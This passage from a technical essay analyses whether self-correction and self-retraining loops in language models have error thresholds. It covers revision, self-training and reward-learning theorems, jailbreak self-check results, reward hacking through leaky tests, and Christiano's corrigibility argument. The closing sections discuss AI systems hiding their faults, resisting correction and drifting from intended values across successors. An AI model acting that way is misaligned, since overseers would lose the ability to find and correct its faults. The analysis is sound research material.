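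Prompts can also lower the end point, Upp. When Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama-3-8B abandoned right answers more often, Upp fell below the model's initial accuracy on GSM8K, and accuracy fell towards Upp. They wrote that their theory all but implies "the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning correction without outside feedback. This goes too far, since Upp depends on the model and prompt, and Liu and Meng raised it with a single instruction. Yang and colleagues make a stronger case for the value of an outside reference. If a perfect verifier protects every right answer, EIR is zero and accuracy approaches 100% from any starting point. With an ECR of 30%, a model that starts at 70% passes 99% after ten rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated such a verifier with the answer key.

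### What would create a tipping point

Let *x* be the share of errors before a round. A round does harm if

EIR / ECR > *x* / (1 − *x*)

The right side is the odds of error, which are 1 to 3 if a quarter of the answers are wrong and 3 to 1 if three quarters are. If the rates are fixed, the left side is constant, so rounds of self-correction do harm when errors are rare and help when they are common. A starting-error threshold needs the opposite pattern. EIR/ECR must be below the odds when errors are rare and above them when errors are common, so the critic has to get worse faster than the answers it judges.

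A critic that gets worse at the same pace as the system doesn't necessarily create an error threshold. Suppose a critic has ECR = 0.6(1 − *x*) and EIR = 0.2*x*, where *x* is the system's error rate. As *x* rises, the critic fixes a smaller share of wrong answers and spoils a larger share of correct ones. But EIR/ECR is always one third of the odds of error, so every round reduces the error rate, even if the system starts at 90% error.

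Now square both terms, so that ECR = 0.6(1 − *x*)² and EIR = 0.2*x*². EIR/ECR is then one third of the odds *squared*, and it overtakes the odds when they reach 3 to 1, at *x* = 75%. The change in error over one round is

(1 − *x*) × EIR − *x* × ECR = *x*(1 − *x*)(0.8*x* − 0.6)

which is negative below 75% and positive above. A system that starts at 70% error improves very slowly at first, to 64% after five rounds, but reaches 48% after ten and 0.4% after twenty. One that starts at 80% climbs to 89% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty.

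Squares like these could arise if good judgment had to succeed twice. To repair a bad answer, the critic must recognise that it is bad and then choose a good replacement. To spoil a good answer, it must misjudge the answer and also prefer a bad replacement. If soundness of judgment falls with *x* at both steps, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the two chances multiply. The example also assumes that the critic of a faultless system never spoils anything. Suppose instead that clumsy editing adds a constant *f* to EIR, whatever the state of the system. The fixed points other than 100% error are then

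*x* = (0.6 ± √(0.36 − 3.2*f*)) / 1.6

If *f* is 1%, the good end point rises from zero to 1.7% error and the tipping point falls from 75% to 73%. If *f* is 5%, they are at 9.5% and 65%. They meet at 37.5% when *f* reaches 11.25%, and for any larger *f* the loop ends in 100% error wherever it starts. So this loop, like the majority-vote recursion, has a threshold for per-round noise as well as one for starting error.

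A tipping point requires some way for errors in the system to impair its critic. An ordinary revision loop mostly lacks one. A model reviews its answer about leap years equally well whether it got 10 or 90 of the other questions wrong, because its weights are the same in both cases. Retraining provides a way, since bad outputs can alter the weights the model uses to judge answers. Faulty early steps in a single long answer can also mislead the critic about later ones. A tipping point is therefore more plausible in loops that change the model than in those that only change its answers.

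Comparisons between models don't show the required pattern, and some show the reverse. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that by the third round GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and a Claude model 61%, while the stronger DeepSeek had corrected no more than about 20%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's, and a slip is easier to catch on a second look than a misunderstood problem. If the same holds for values, the faults that remain in a nearly aligned model will be the ones its own critic is least able to detect. But these models were trained differently, so the comparison can't show how one model's critic would change as that model improved.

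### How the critic's accuracy enters

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of what may happen inside a round. A model that revises its work reads a text containing the request, its earlier answers and a verdict on each. Its weights don't change, so any improvement has to come from how it processes this text. The paper studies a simplified task in which each answer is a list of numbers and each verdict is a score. The model sees answers of varying quality with their scores, but never the correct answer.

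They proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can have weights for which processing such a text amounts to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. The quantity it improves is a measure of how well the output fits the ranking of the answers. With two earlier answers, one step is

new output = old output + 2ηβ × (higher-scored answer − lower-scored answer)

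where η is the size of the step and β, between 0 and 1, is larger if the old output is closer to the lower-scored answer. The output moves away from the answer that the critic disliked and towards the one it preferred. If the critic gets the ranking wrong, the same mechanism pushes the output the other way.

If the old output is equally far from both answers, so that β is one half, and the critic ranks them correctly with probability *q*, then the average movement towards the better answer is η(2*q* − 1) times the difference between the two answers. Revision therefore helps on average only if *q* is above 50%. This threshold for the critic's accuracy does not depend on the starting error. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether trained language models have anything like them.

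Wang and colleagues' experiments on real models fit the theory reasonably well. They used questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, such as whether a grandson or his grandfather was uncomfortable using a phone, where the right answer is often that the text gives too little information to tell. They gave Vicuna-7b, a small open model, verdicts on its first answers and made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of those verdicts false. Accuracy after revision fell in an almost straight line as that share rose. When the model judged its own answers, it improved most on the kinds of bias it judged most accurately. It benefited from up to three rounds of revision when given true verdicts, but its performance began to decline after about one round when it relied on its own.

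If results depend linearly on the critic's accuracy, as the straight line suggests, and that accuracy falls linearly with the system's own error, then the system behaves like the first invented critic above and has no tipping point. A tipping point would require a nonlinear relationship somewhere else. One small model tested on one set of questions can't settle this, but its results show no sign of nonlinearity.

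A model can also be much better at judging responses than at writing them. Wang and colleagues tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. When asked to check their harmful responses, the models almost always classified them as harmful. A self-check and a revision reduced the success rate of one type of attack on Vicuna from 95% to 1%, and of another from 91% to 29%. This is the most favourable case for self-critique in matters of value, because blatant harm is easier to detect than to avoid when a prompt is designed to elicit it. In the stereotype experiments, however, a model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve its answers even when the verdicts were correct.

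### Where the assumptions fail for values

**Fixed rates.** Rates measured on one set of cases often don't apply to another. Reitich predicted accuracy after a round to within 0.8 percentage points on average when the new arithmetic problems had the same mix of difficulty as the old ones. When all the new problems had the same level of difficulty, the average error was 7.1 points. Extra context can also change the rates. Llama 3.2 broke 28 of 357 working programs when it revised them on its own, and 100 when it also saw material from another model. Requests that involve values change with users, events and fashions, so a developer can't expect last month's rates to hold.

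The overall ECR can also fall when the critic does not change. Suppose that half of the wrong answers are slips, which a round repairs 60% of the time, and half are misconceptions, which it repairs 5% of the time. Ignoring new errors, the overall ECR is 32.5% in the first round, 21% in the second and 13% in the third, because the slips are repaired faster and the remaining errors are increasingly misconceptions. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of repeated repair of computer code, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. This kind of fall in ECR is not evidence of a starting-error threshold, because each question still follows its own straight line to its own end point.

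The two-state model has no memory of earlier rounds, so it treats all wrong answers alike, however they came about. Reitich tested this assumption with two successive operations on arithmetic problems and found that the correctness of the intermediate answer alone predicted the final result fairly well on average, though the discrepancy reached 13 points in one group of problems. History matters a great deal in the many practical loops that stop revising an answer once the critic accepts it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that when models checked their own answers about medical images, false acceptances locked initial errors into later rounds.

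Delay is another form of memory, and it can make a correction loop unstable. For example, a model might start one unit too permissive, with each correction removing 120% of the measured deviation. If the measurement is current, the deviation goes from 1 to −0.2 (slightly too cautious) and then to 0.04. If the measurement is one round old, the deviation swings more and more widely, following the sequence 1, 1, −0.2, −1.4, −1.2, 0.5, 1.9. Whatever its initial size, the deviation dies out only if corrections stay below 200% without the delay, or below 100% with it. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (Itkin, 2026) found an instability of this general kind in groups of models that exchanged beliefs for or against something. The instability disappeared when the models answered factual questions with grounded verification, where a correct answer persists once reached. Values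 resemble the beliefs more than the facts, because a model can err on either side of the intended position and a correction can overshoot.

Reitich's method requires a rule for success that others can audit, though not a unique correct answer. Without such a rule, a developer can observe only that the outputs settle. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes this settling in GPT-5.5, which repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most of the changes came in the first few rounds, and the size of the edits then shrank roughly exponentially as each text approached a version that the model preferred. This curve reflects only the model's preferences, although it has the same shape as the one Yang and colleagues found for accuracy.

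Counting how many outputs the critic accepts is a poor substitute. Wu and colleagues give the formula

acceptance rate = *f* + (1 − *f* − *m*) × Acc

where *f* is the share of bad outputs that the critic accepts and *m* is the share of good ones that it rejects. As long as *f* and *m* are constant and the critic does better than chance, acceptance and accuracy rise and fall together. A critic that grows more lenient breaks this link. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% while *f* rises from 40% to 60% and *m* drops from 10% to 5%, the acceptance rate goes *up*, from 80% to 81%.

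## Theorems on training a model with imperfect verdicts

Learning theorists have proved results about several kinds of retraining loop, and the starting point matters in only some of them. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) give the clearest threshold for starting error in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*. They proved that a classifier can approach the lowest possible error by training only on its own labels, if its initial error is below a fixed constant.

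### A first labeller that is good enough

The task is to sort examples into two classes. Each example is a list of measurements, treated as a point in space. The points of one class scatter around a centre and those of the other class around its mirror image, equally in all directions and more thinly further out. The best classifier is the flat boundary halfway between the two centres. The learner begins with a tilted boundary, perhaps one fitted to a few human labels, and sees no true labels afterwards. In each round it labels a fresh batch of points according to which side of the boundary they fall on, then adjusts the boundary to fit those labels with more confidence.

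It isn't obvious that this could teach the learner anything, since it already agrees with every label. But confidence here means distance from the boundary, so training pushes the boundary out of crowded regions and towards the gap between the clusters. Frei and colleagues showed that each step turns the boundary the right way if the error is at most

*R*² / (72 × *L* × *U*)

Here the scatter has a density of at least 1/*U* within a distance *R* of its centre in any two-dimensional view, and *L* depends on the training method (1 in the most favourable case). They also showed that the boundary never ends up further from the correct one than it started. The condition therefore holds again in the next round, and the tilt becomes as small as the amount of data allows.

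For bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters, the formula gives a limit of at most 0.16%, so the clusters must barely overlap. The theorem guarantees success below this limit but doesn't imply failure above it, and the true threshold in this setting is far higher. With unlimited data, the threshold is a starting error of 50%. Training always turns the boundary towards the nearer of the correct position and the same position with the labels swapped, so a learner that starts at 45% ends with the best classifier, while one that starts at 55% ends with that classifier's labels reversed. With limited data, chance may decide the outcome when the starting error is close to 50%.

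The gap in the data therefore determines where the boundary goes, and the initial classifier only determines which side gets which label. For this to work with values, good and bad answers would have to form two clusters, and training would have to find the gap between those clusters rather than some other gap. If polite and rude answers differ more visibly than honest and dishonest ones, the boundary may separate polite answers from rude ones instead. Frei and colleagues cite an earlier proof that self-training learns to ignore misleading measurements of this sort, provided that the initial classifier does not rely on them much. In that result, the kind of error in the initial classifier matters as well as the amount.

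Such a loop can also fail because each round is too noisy. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, studied a learner that replaces its classifier in each round with an average of points it has just labelled itself. In one of their examples, each point has 400 measurements, a first classifier built from 20 human labels is wrong 35% of the time, and the best possible error is 9%. Their formula implies that with 400 fresh unlabelled points per round, the error falls to 28%, then 21%, then 17%, and settles near 15%. With 80 points per round, it drifts towards 50%, even from a perfect start. The dividing line is about 94 points per round. This noise threshold comes from too little data in each round and involves no outside judge.

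### Students that outdo their teachers

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to neural networks, whose boundaries can have any shape. A teacher model labels the examples, and a student model learns to fit these labels while giving the same answer to nearly identical examples, such as two slightly altered copies of a photograph.

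The proof assumes a condition called expansion: for any small set of examples from one class, the set of all their close neighbours in that class must be at least *c* times as large. If the teacher has labelled a patch of dog photographs as cats, expansion means that the patch borders on a larger number of correctly labelled dogs. A student that repeated the mistake and gave neighbours the same label would have to label those dogs as cats too. It would then disagree with the teacher on more photographs than if it had labelled the patch as dogs. The student that fits best is therefore more accurate than its teacher.

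The theorem requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of every class, and the expansion factor to be above 3. Then

student's error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × teacher's error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × *μ*

where *μ* is the share of examples that a slight alteration can carry into another class. For this formula, *c* is the expansion factor or 1 divided by the teacher's error on its worst class, whichever is smaller. If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, *c* is 6 and *μ* is 0.1%, the student's error is at most 4.2%. As the teacher's error approaches a third, *c* falls to 3, the first factor rises to 1, and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

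Wei and colleagues analysed a single round. With two classes of equal size, however, the conditions in this example still hold when the student becomes the next teacher, and the bound falls to 1.9%, then 1.0% and eventually 0.4%. A loop that starts with an error below one third can therefore provably improve, but the proof does not show that a loop starting above one third fails.

Unlike von Neumann's theorem, this one doesn't need independent errors. The teacher's mistakes may all lie in one patch, as long as the patch has enough correct neighbours. But the theorem makes assumptions about the subject matter that values may not satisfy. "Help me track my phone" and "help me track my wife's phone" differ by one word and call for different answers. If a misconception covers a whole kind of request that resembles no other, there are no correct neighbours to correct it.

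### When the judge decides the outcome

Many training loops add a judge that discards some of the labels. *Beyond Model Collapse*, a study of training on machine-made data, contains a sharp threshold for this case. Suppose that a random share *p* of the labels is wrong, and that the judge keeps a share *φ* of the right ones and *ψ* of the wrong ones. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) proves that a simple classifier trained on an unlimited supply of the remaining labels becomes perfectly accurate if

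*p* < 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

and perfectly inaccurate if *p* is above that level. The formula is a majority condition, since it holds exactly when the judge keeps more right labels than wrong ones. With no judge, the limit is 50%. A judge that keeps 90% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%, and a perfect judge raises it to 100%. The transition is so sharp because random errors cancel out in a large enough sample.

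In reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, the starting error can drop out of the condition altogether. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO, a common training method in which a model answers the same question several times and learns from the answers whose reward is above the group's average. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers a given question badly. The judge accepts good answers at the true positive rate (TPR) and bad answers at the false positive rate (FPR). The difference between them is Youden's index:

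*J* = TPR − FPR

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a judge that prefers bad answers. The average acceptance rate is TPR − *Jp*. GRPO scores each answer by the gap between its reward and this average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, *σ*. The average scores are therefore

good answer: *Jp*/*σ*

bad answer: −*J*(1 − *p*)/*σ*

For example, if TPR is 80%, FPR is 50% and the model is wrong 60% of the time, the judge accepts 62% of all answers. A good answer earns 0.18 more than the average and a bad one 0.12 less, before the division by *σ*. The gap between the two scores is always *J*/*σ*, and the error changes at the rate

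−*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where *η* is the size of the training steps. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice because progress slows near 0% and 100% error for two reasons. The answers then offer little contrast to learn from, and the model's probabilities respond less to a given adjustment.

Apart from the minus sign and *J*, everything in this expression is positive, so the error falls towards zero from any starting point below 100% if *J* is above zero, and rises towards 100% if *J* is below zero. Given time, even a judge that accepts 80% of good answers and 70% of bad ones is enough to bring the error towards zero. Unlike in the steady loop of the earlier sections, its small advantage accumulates over many comparisons.

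The exception is a model that *never* answers a question correctly. The judge then has no correct answers to reward, so the model's error stays at 100%. A model that is almost always wrong improves very slowly. According to the formula, progress at 99% error is several hundred times slower than at 50%.

Developers often add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before training. Rad and colleagues showed that the loop then has a single end point, which lies between zero and the reference model's error if *J* is positive. A worse starting model can therefore lead to a worse result, but there is no threshold. They also found that the most common good answer displaces the others. This does little harm in arithmetic, but people who ask for advice about grief would all get much the same reply.

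To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversed some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| *J* | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
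| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The change of direction at *J* = 0 is clear. The evidence that noise affects only the speed of learning is much weaker, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind. The collapse at *J* = −0.1 was much faster than the gains at *J* = 0.3, although the formula suggests it should be slower. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and marked as wrong.

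The two runs with *J* = 0.3 differ because *σ* depends on the type of mistake. At 87% error, about where the model began, the formula gives learning 2.3 times faster with a judge that rejects good answers than with one that accepts bad ones. At 5% error, it gives learning about 3.7 times faster with the judge that accepts bad answers. So if the judge's mistakes are random, an overly strict judge could slow the training of a nearly aligned model more than an overly lenient one.

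These results assume that the judge's error rates are fixed. If a model judges itself and its judgment worsens as its answers do, a starting-error threshold can return, as it did for the declining critic in the previous section. With *J* = 0.6 − *p*, for example, training reduces the error if it starts below 60% and increases it if it starts above. A model that rewards its own majority answer has such a threshold on each question. Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates in their theory but did not test them.

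### Mistakes that the judge repeats

*J* also applies to each question separately. A judge with an average *J* of 0.7 might still rate flattery above honesty whenever a user shares a poem, and training would then make the model worse on poems while its average score rose. Even on a single question, *J* can be misleading, because the judge may be more lenient toward some kinds of bad answer than others.

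*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which the judge accepted bad answers that followed a pattern involving the word "python". When it accepted all of them, training collapsed. When it accepted 80%, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the pattern and learned almost normally. Selection explains these results well. A bad answer that always passes gets as much reward as a good one, so it can take over if it is easier to produce, but one that passes half the time gets less reward and dies out. A positive *J* is therefore not enough, because the judge must accept good answers more often than *any* kind of bad answer the model can produce.

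In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether naturally occurring mistakes of this kind do harm. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks whose automatic tests are known to let some wrong programs through. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One received rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a set of about 105 extra tests. Zhang fixed the design and the criterion for success before running the comparison.

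On new tasks, the model trained with the weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind. The statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Yet the weak tests had rewarded many incorrect programs. On the tasks with known leaks, 46% of the accepted programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Zhang examined all 2,821 such cases and found that about 48% of the programs were wrong, while most of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how the software ran them.

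These tests still separated right from wrong on average, so *J* was positive, and the theory correctly predicts that wrong programs would not take over. It also predicts that they would die out, which mostly did not happen. Their share of the accepted programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. This is probably because a wrong program that always passes gets the same reward as a right one, so training does not favor either. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training preserved existing mistakes rather than adding new ones. The share did not grow in runs twice as long either, although the test could have missed a moderate rise in one family. All the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones might be better at finding wrong programs that pass.

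### Confidence in one's own answer

The most optimistic theorem about self-critique comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, they analysed a model that scores its own answers and trains on the scores, and proved a bound in which the influence of the initial model fades exponentially over the rounds. They concluded that such loops can overcome a poor start, but this conclusion depends on what they count as a reward and as success.

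The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. In the original Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model instead grades its answers in words and numbers. A round fails on a question if the new model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − *δ* or less, for some small *δ*. Neither the reward nor the definition of failure depends on whether the answer is right.

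Rewarding likely answers makes them more likely. In its simplest form, a round squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 50%, the right answer 40% and a third answer 10%.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 38.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
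| 3 | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

By the theorem's standard, this loop succeeds for any *δ* above 2.7%. The right answer would have won in the same way if it had started with 50%. The theorem is therefore about consistency, and whether the final answer is correct depends on which answer leads at the start. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim at "an external true preference" and that the model "aligns internally". Consistency has some value, because a model whose leading answer is usually right will give it more reliably. But the process has the same effect on a model whose leading answer is usually wrong.

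Even for consistency, the start matters more than the conclusion implies. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the chance of failure after *T* rounds is proportional to

1/√*c* + √*κ* / (1 + √(*nc*))^((*T* − 1)/2)

where *n* is the number of training examples per round. The second term fades, and it contains *κ*, the average over all questions of 1 divided by the initial model's confidence in its top answer. The first term is permanent, and *c* is the model's lowest confidence in a top answer on any question in any round, *including* before the first. It follows that *κ* can never exceed 1/*c*. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, and an initial model with very low confidence on even one question weakens the guarantee for good.

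### Converging on the verifier's opinion

An external judge can supply information that the model lacks, but it also adds its own bias. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly generates data and retrains on what remains after a verifier discards data that look wrong. In the paper's mathematical setting, the model estimates a list of numbers. The verifier has its own estimate of those numbers, called its centre, and accepts data close enough to what the centre predicts.

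They proved that the model converges to the verifier's centre if the amount of accepted data grows without limit. In each round, the average distance to the centre shrinks by at least a fixed factor, apart from random noise. The starting point has no effect on the destination, and neither does the verifier's strictness, which only changes the speed. The result depends on the verifier's bias, the distance between its centre and the truth:

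- With an unbiased verifier, the model converges to the truth.
- With a mildly biased one, it can improve at first and then stall or get worse.
- With a strongly biased one, it ends up worse than it began.

The middle case is the most likely in practice and the easiest to misread. Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 1 and the model starts at −2. If each round removes 30% of the distance to the centre, the model moves to −1.1, −0.47, −0.03, 0.28 and 0.50, and eventually approaches 1. It almost reaches the truth after three rounds, then moves steadily away from it. The model would keep improving by the verifier's standard, so a developer would need an outside reference to know when to stop. A model that starts at 0.2, closer to the truth than the verifier is, gets worse from the first round.

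In a test with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic tenth of its own output, as selected by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images. On a standard measure of distance from real images, the generator reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse, and without a verifier the images deteriorated badly. The loop had passed on to the generator much of what the verifier had learned from real images.

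This conclusion seems to conflict with Rad and colleagues' result that any judge better than chance leads to perfection. The results differ because random mistakes cancel out over many verdicts, whereas a bias pushes in the same direction every time. A critic trained on the same text as the model, with the same blind spots, is closer to the biased verifier.

Real data can play a similar role when there is no verifier. Yi and colleagues cite several works, including *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), for the finding that mixing real data into each round stabilises a model trained on its own output. For example, suppose that retraining a model only on its own output would increase its deviation from the real data by 10%, and that including a share *w* of real data reduces the new deviation by that same share. After each round the deviation is (1 − *w*) ×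 1.1 times its old value, so it shrinks if *w* is above about 9%, whatever the initial deviation.

If worse models magnify their deviations more, the outcome also depends on the starting model. If a model at distance *d* magnifies its deviation by a factor of 1 + *d*, the deviation shrinks only if *d* is below *w*/(1 − *w*), which is 0.25 with 20% real data and 1 with 50%. With more real data, the starting model can therefore be worse and still improve. For values, the equivalent of real data would be fresh human judgments in every round.

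The table compares the results. Several of the limits are sufficient conditions, so a loop may still succeed beyond them.

| Result | Is there a threshold? | In which quantity? | Where the loop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | Yes, a sufficient one | Starting error: at most 0.16% for Gaussian clusters in the proof, 50% with unlimited data | Near the best possible classifier |
| Oymak and Gulcu | Yes | Fresh data per round: about 94 points in the example | A fixed point short of the best classifier, or a coin flip |
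| Wei and colleagues | Yes, a sufficient one | Teacher's error: below one third in every class | One round analysed; the student's error is bounded |
| *Beyond Model Collapse* | Yes, a sharp one | Share of wrong labels: 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*) | All right or all wrong |
| Rad and colleagues | Yes, a sharp one | Quality of the judge: *J* = 0 | No errors or only errors |
| Fu and colleagues | None for consistency | For correctness, the right answer must lead at the start | Confidence in the model's own top answer |
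| Yi and colleagues | None in the starting error | The verifier's bias sets the final error | The verifier's centre |
| *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* | Yes, in the simple calculation above | Share of real data: 9% in the first example | Close to the real data |

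## The argument that a nearly aligned AI would correct itself

In the theorems on retraining, the designers fix the procedure and the model can't change it. An AI that does research or designs its own successor could change the procedure, and it might report its faults and help to remove them, or it might hide them. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that an AI whose values are close enough to the intended ones would help, so its remaining errors would shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano described the argument as "still not quite right and not at all formal", but it remains the best-known reason to expect alignment to have a threshold for starting error.

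An AI is corrigible if it helps its overseers correct it, or at least does not resist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates a narrow definition by Soares and colleagues. Under this definition, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from asking, does not seek its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its goal. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps people find out whether they built the right system, understand what it is doing, clarify what they want, and stay in control.

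### From rough values to better ones

Christiano's argument has five steps:

1. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences.
2. An agent that pursues a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will therefore tend to pass the distortion on.
3. A corrigible agent wants its successors to share the *overseer's* preferences instead.
4. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can know that the overseer would like the approximation to improve.
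5. It therefore builds a successor with a better approximation, and the successor does the same.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about rough knowledge, which is plausible. An AI might misjudge how much pain a patient would accept for a longer life, yet correctly predict that the patient does not want to be lied to about the choice. Christiano argues that it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise a deception, and that a more capable AI would judge this better. He sets aside the danger that the AI's predictions will fail in situations unlike its training, but suggests addressing it by training the AI on cases designed to make it fail.

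Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. In terms of thresholds, the basin is the set of starting errors that can be repaired, and its edge is a starting-error threshold. He compares a chain of AI systems inside the basin to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does no lasting harm, rather than on a balance beam.

The conclusion also depends on each generation removing more error than it adds, which good intentions alone do not ensure. Christiano allows for some drift, as long as it is too small to disrupt corrigibility. His argument therefore also implies a per-round noise threshold, but he gives no number for the drift or the threshold.

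Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a more recent version of the argument, adds that the AI must be wise and competent enough to build a better successor. It describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems that take over safety research improve their successors' alignment and judgment along with their capabilities. Staying in this basin might take negligible work, or ten times the work of making the systems more capable. The post expresses confidence that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works and how easy it is to enter. It also assumes that developers have already dealt with AI systems that secretly work against them.

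### Wrong aims and resistance to repair

How close an AI's aims are to right doesn't determine whether it will accept correction. Christiano argues that errors in an AI's aims will shrink, but his argument assumes that the AI lets people correct it. Suppose a medical assistant values reassurance slightly too much. If it accepts correction, it will help its overseers fix the problem once they point it out. If it protects its current aims, it has a reason to hide the problem, however small.

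An AI can resist correction without being malicious. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. Hudson proposes a way to modify almost any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts such changes. The method produced the intended behaviour in small simulated worlds and, when applied through prompts, in language models.

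An AI's reason for accepting correction also matters. Christiano warns that some agents might accept it only because doing so serves long-term values they share with their overseer. A slight difference in those values would then make agent and overseer adversaries. The same error in an AI's aims can therefore be harmless or ruinous depending on why the AI accepts correction, so the size of the error alone can't define the edge of the basin.

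Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An agent can accept every correction and still do more harm than good, or do good while resisting shutdown. Nayebi's design puts deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness and caution above the task. With this design, the chance of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and how it plans. The result for many rounds is far weaker. Its conditions can hold only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the round before, and the bound on failure then grows more than ninefold with each round. Real systems may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem gives little reason for confidence in a long chain of successors.

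Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found another difference between kinds of error. They studied agents that can rewrite themselves and that nobody outside can correct. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ. If its aims misjudge the value of each step by at most ε, but it pursues them perfectly, the loss is at most about

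2ε / (1 − γ)

no matter how long it runs. If its aims are right but its choices fall short of the best by up to ε, the possible loss at step *t* is

ε / γ^(*t* − 1)

until nothing is left to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total at stake is 10. Wrong aims cost at most 0.2. Imperfect choices can cost 0.03 by step 11, 1.9 by step 51 and everything by step 67. Discounting makes distant losses look small, so an agent that tolerates a small loss by today's reckoning may accept a change that proves disastrous later. For a chain of AI systems, slight carelessness in designing successors could therefore be more dangerous than slightly wrong values.

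### Copying the last generation or returning to a reference

A simple calculation illustrates the advantage Christiano claims for corrigible agents. Let an AI's position on some question of value be a point on a line, with the intended position at zero. Each generation adds a random error drawn from a bell curve, with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1.

If each generation copies the last, the errors partly cancel, and the typical distance from zero after *n* generations is √*n*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likens the dilution of alignment when AI systems verify one another to making photocopies of photocopies. If each generation instead first removes a share *k* of its distance from a fixed reference at zero, the typical distance levels off at

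1 / √(1 − (1 − *k*)²)

| Generations | Copying | Anchored, *k* = 10% | Anchored, *k* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Anchoring helps even more against errors that all point the same way. If every generation also shifts 0.2 units in one direction, copying without an anchor adds 20 units over 100 generations, while a 30% pull toward the anchor limits the total shift to about 0.7 units.

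A constant pull brings the AI back from any distance, so it produces no threshold for the starting error. A threshold appears only if the pull fails far from the reference, for example because an AI more than 5 units away no longer accepts correction. Ordinary random errors would carry the chain beyond 5 units in about one generation in 2,800 with a 30% pull, and about one in 34 with a 10% pull. Under these assumptions, even a chain that starts with perfect values eventually passes 5 units and then drifts without correction, as it would under plain copying. A good start and a strong pull delay this, which may be all that developers need if people can intervene in the meantime.

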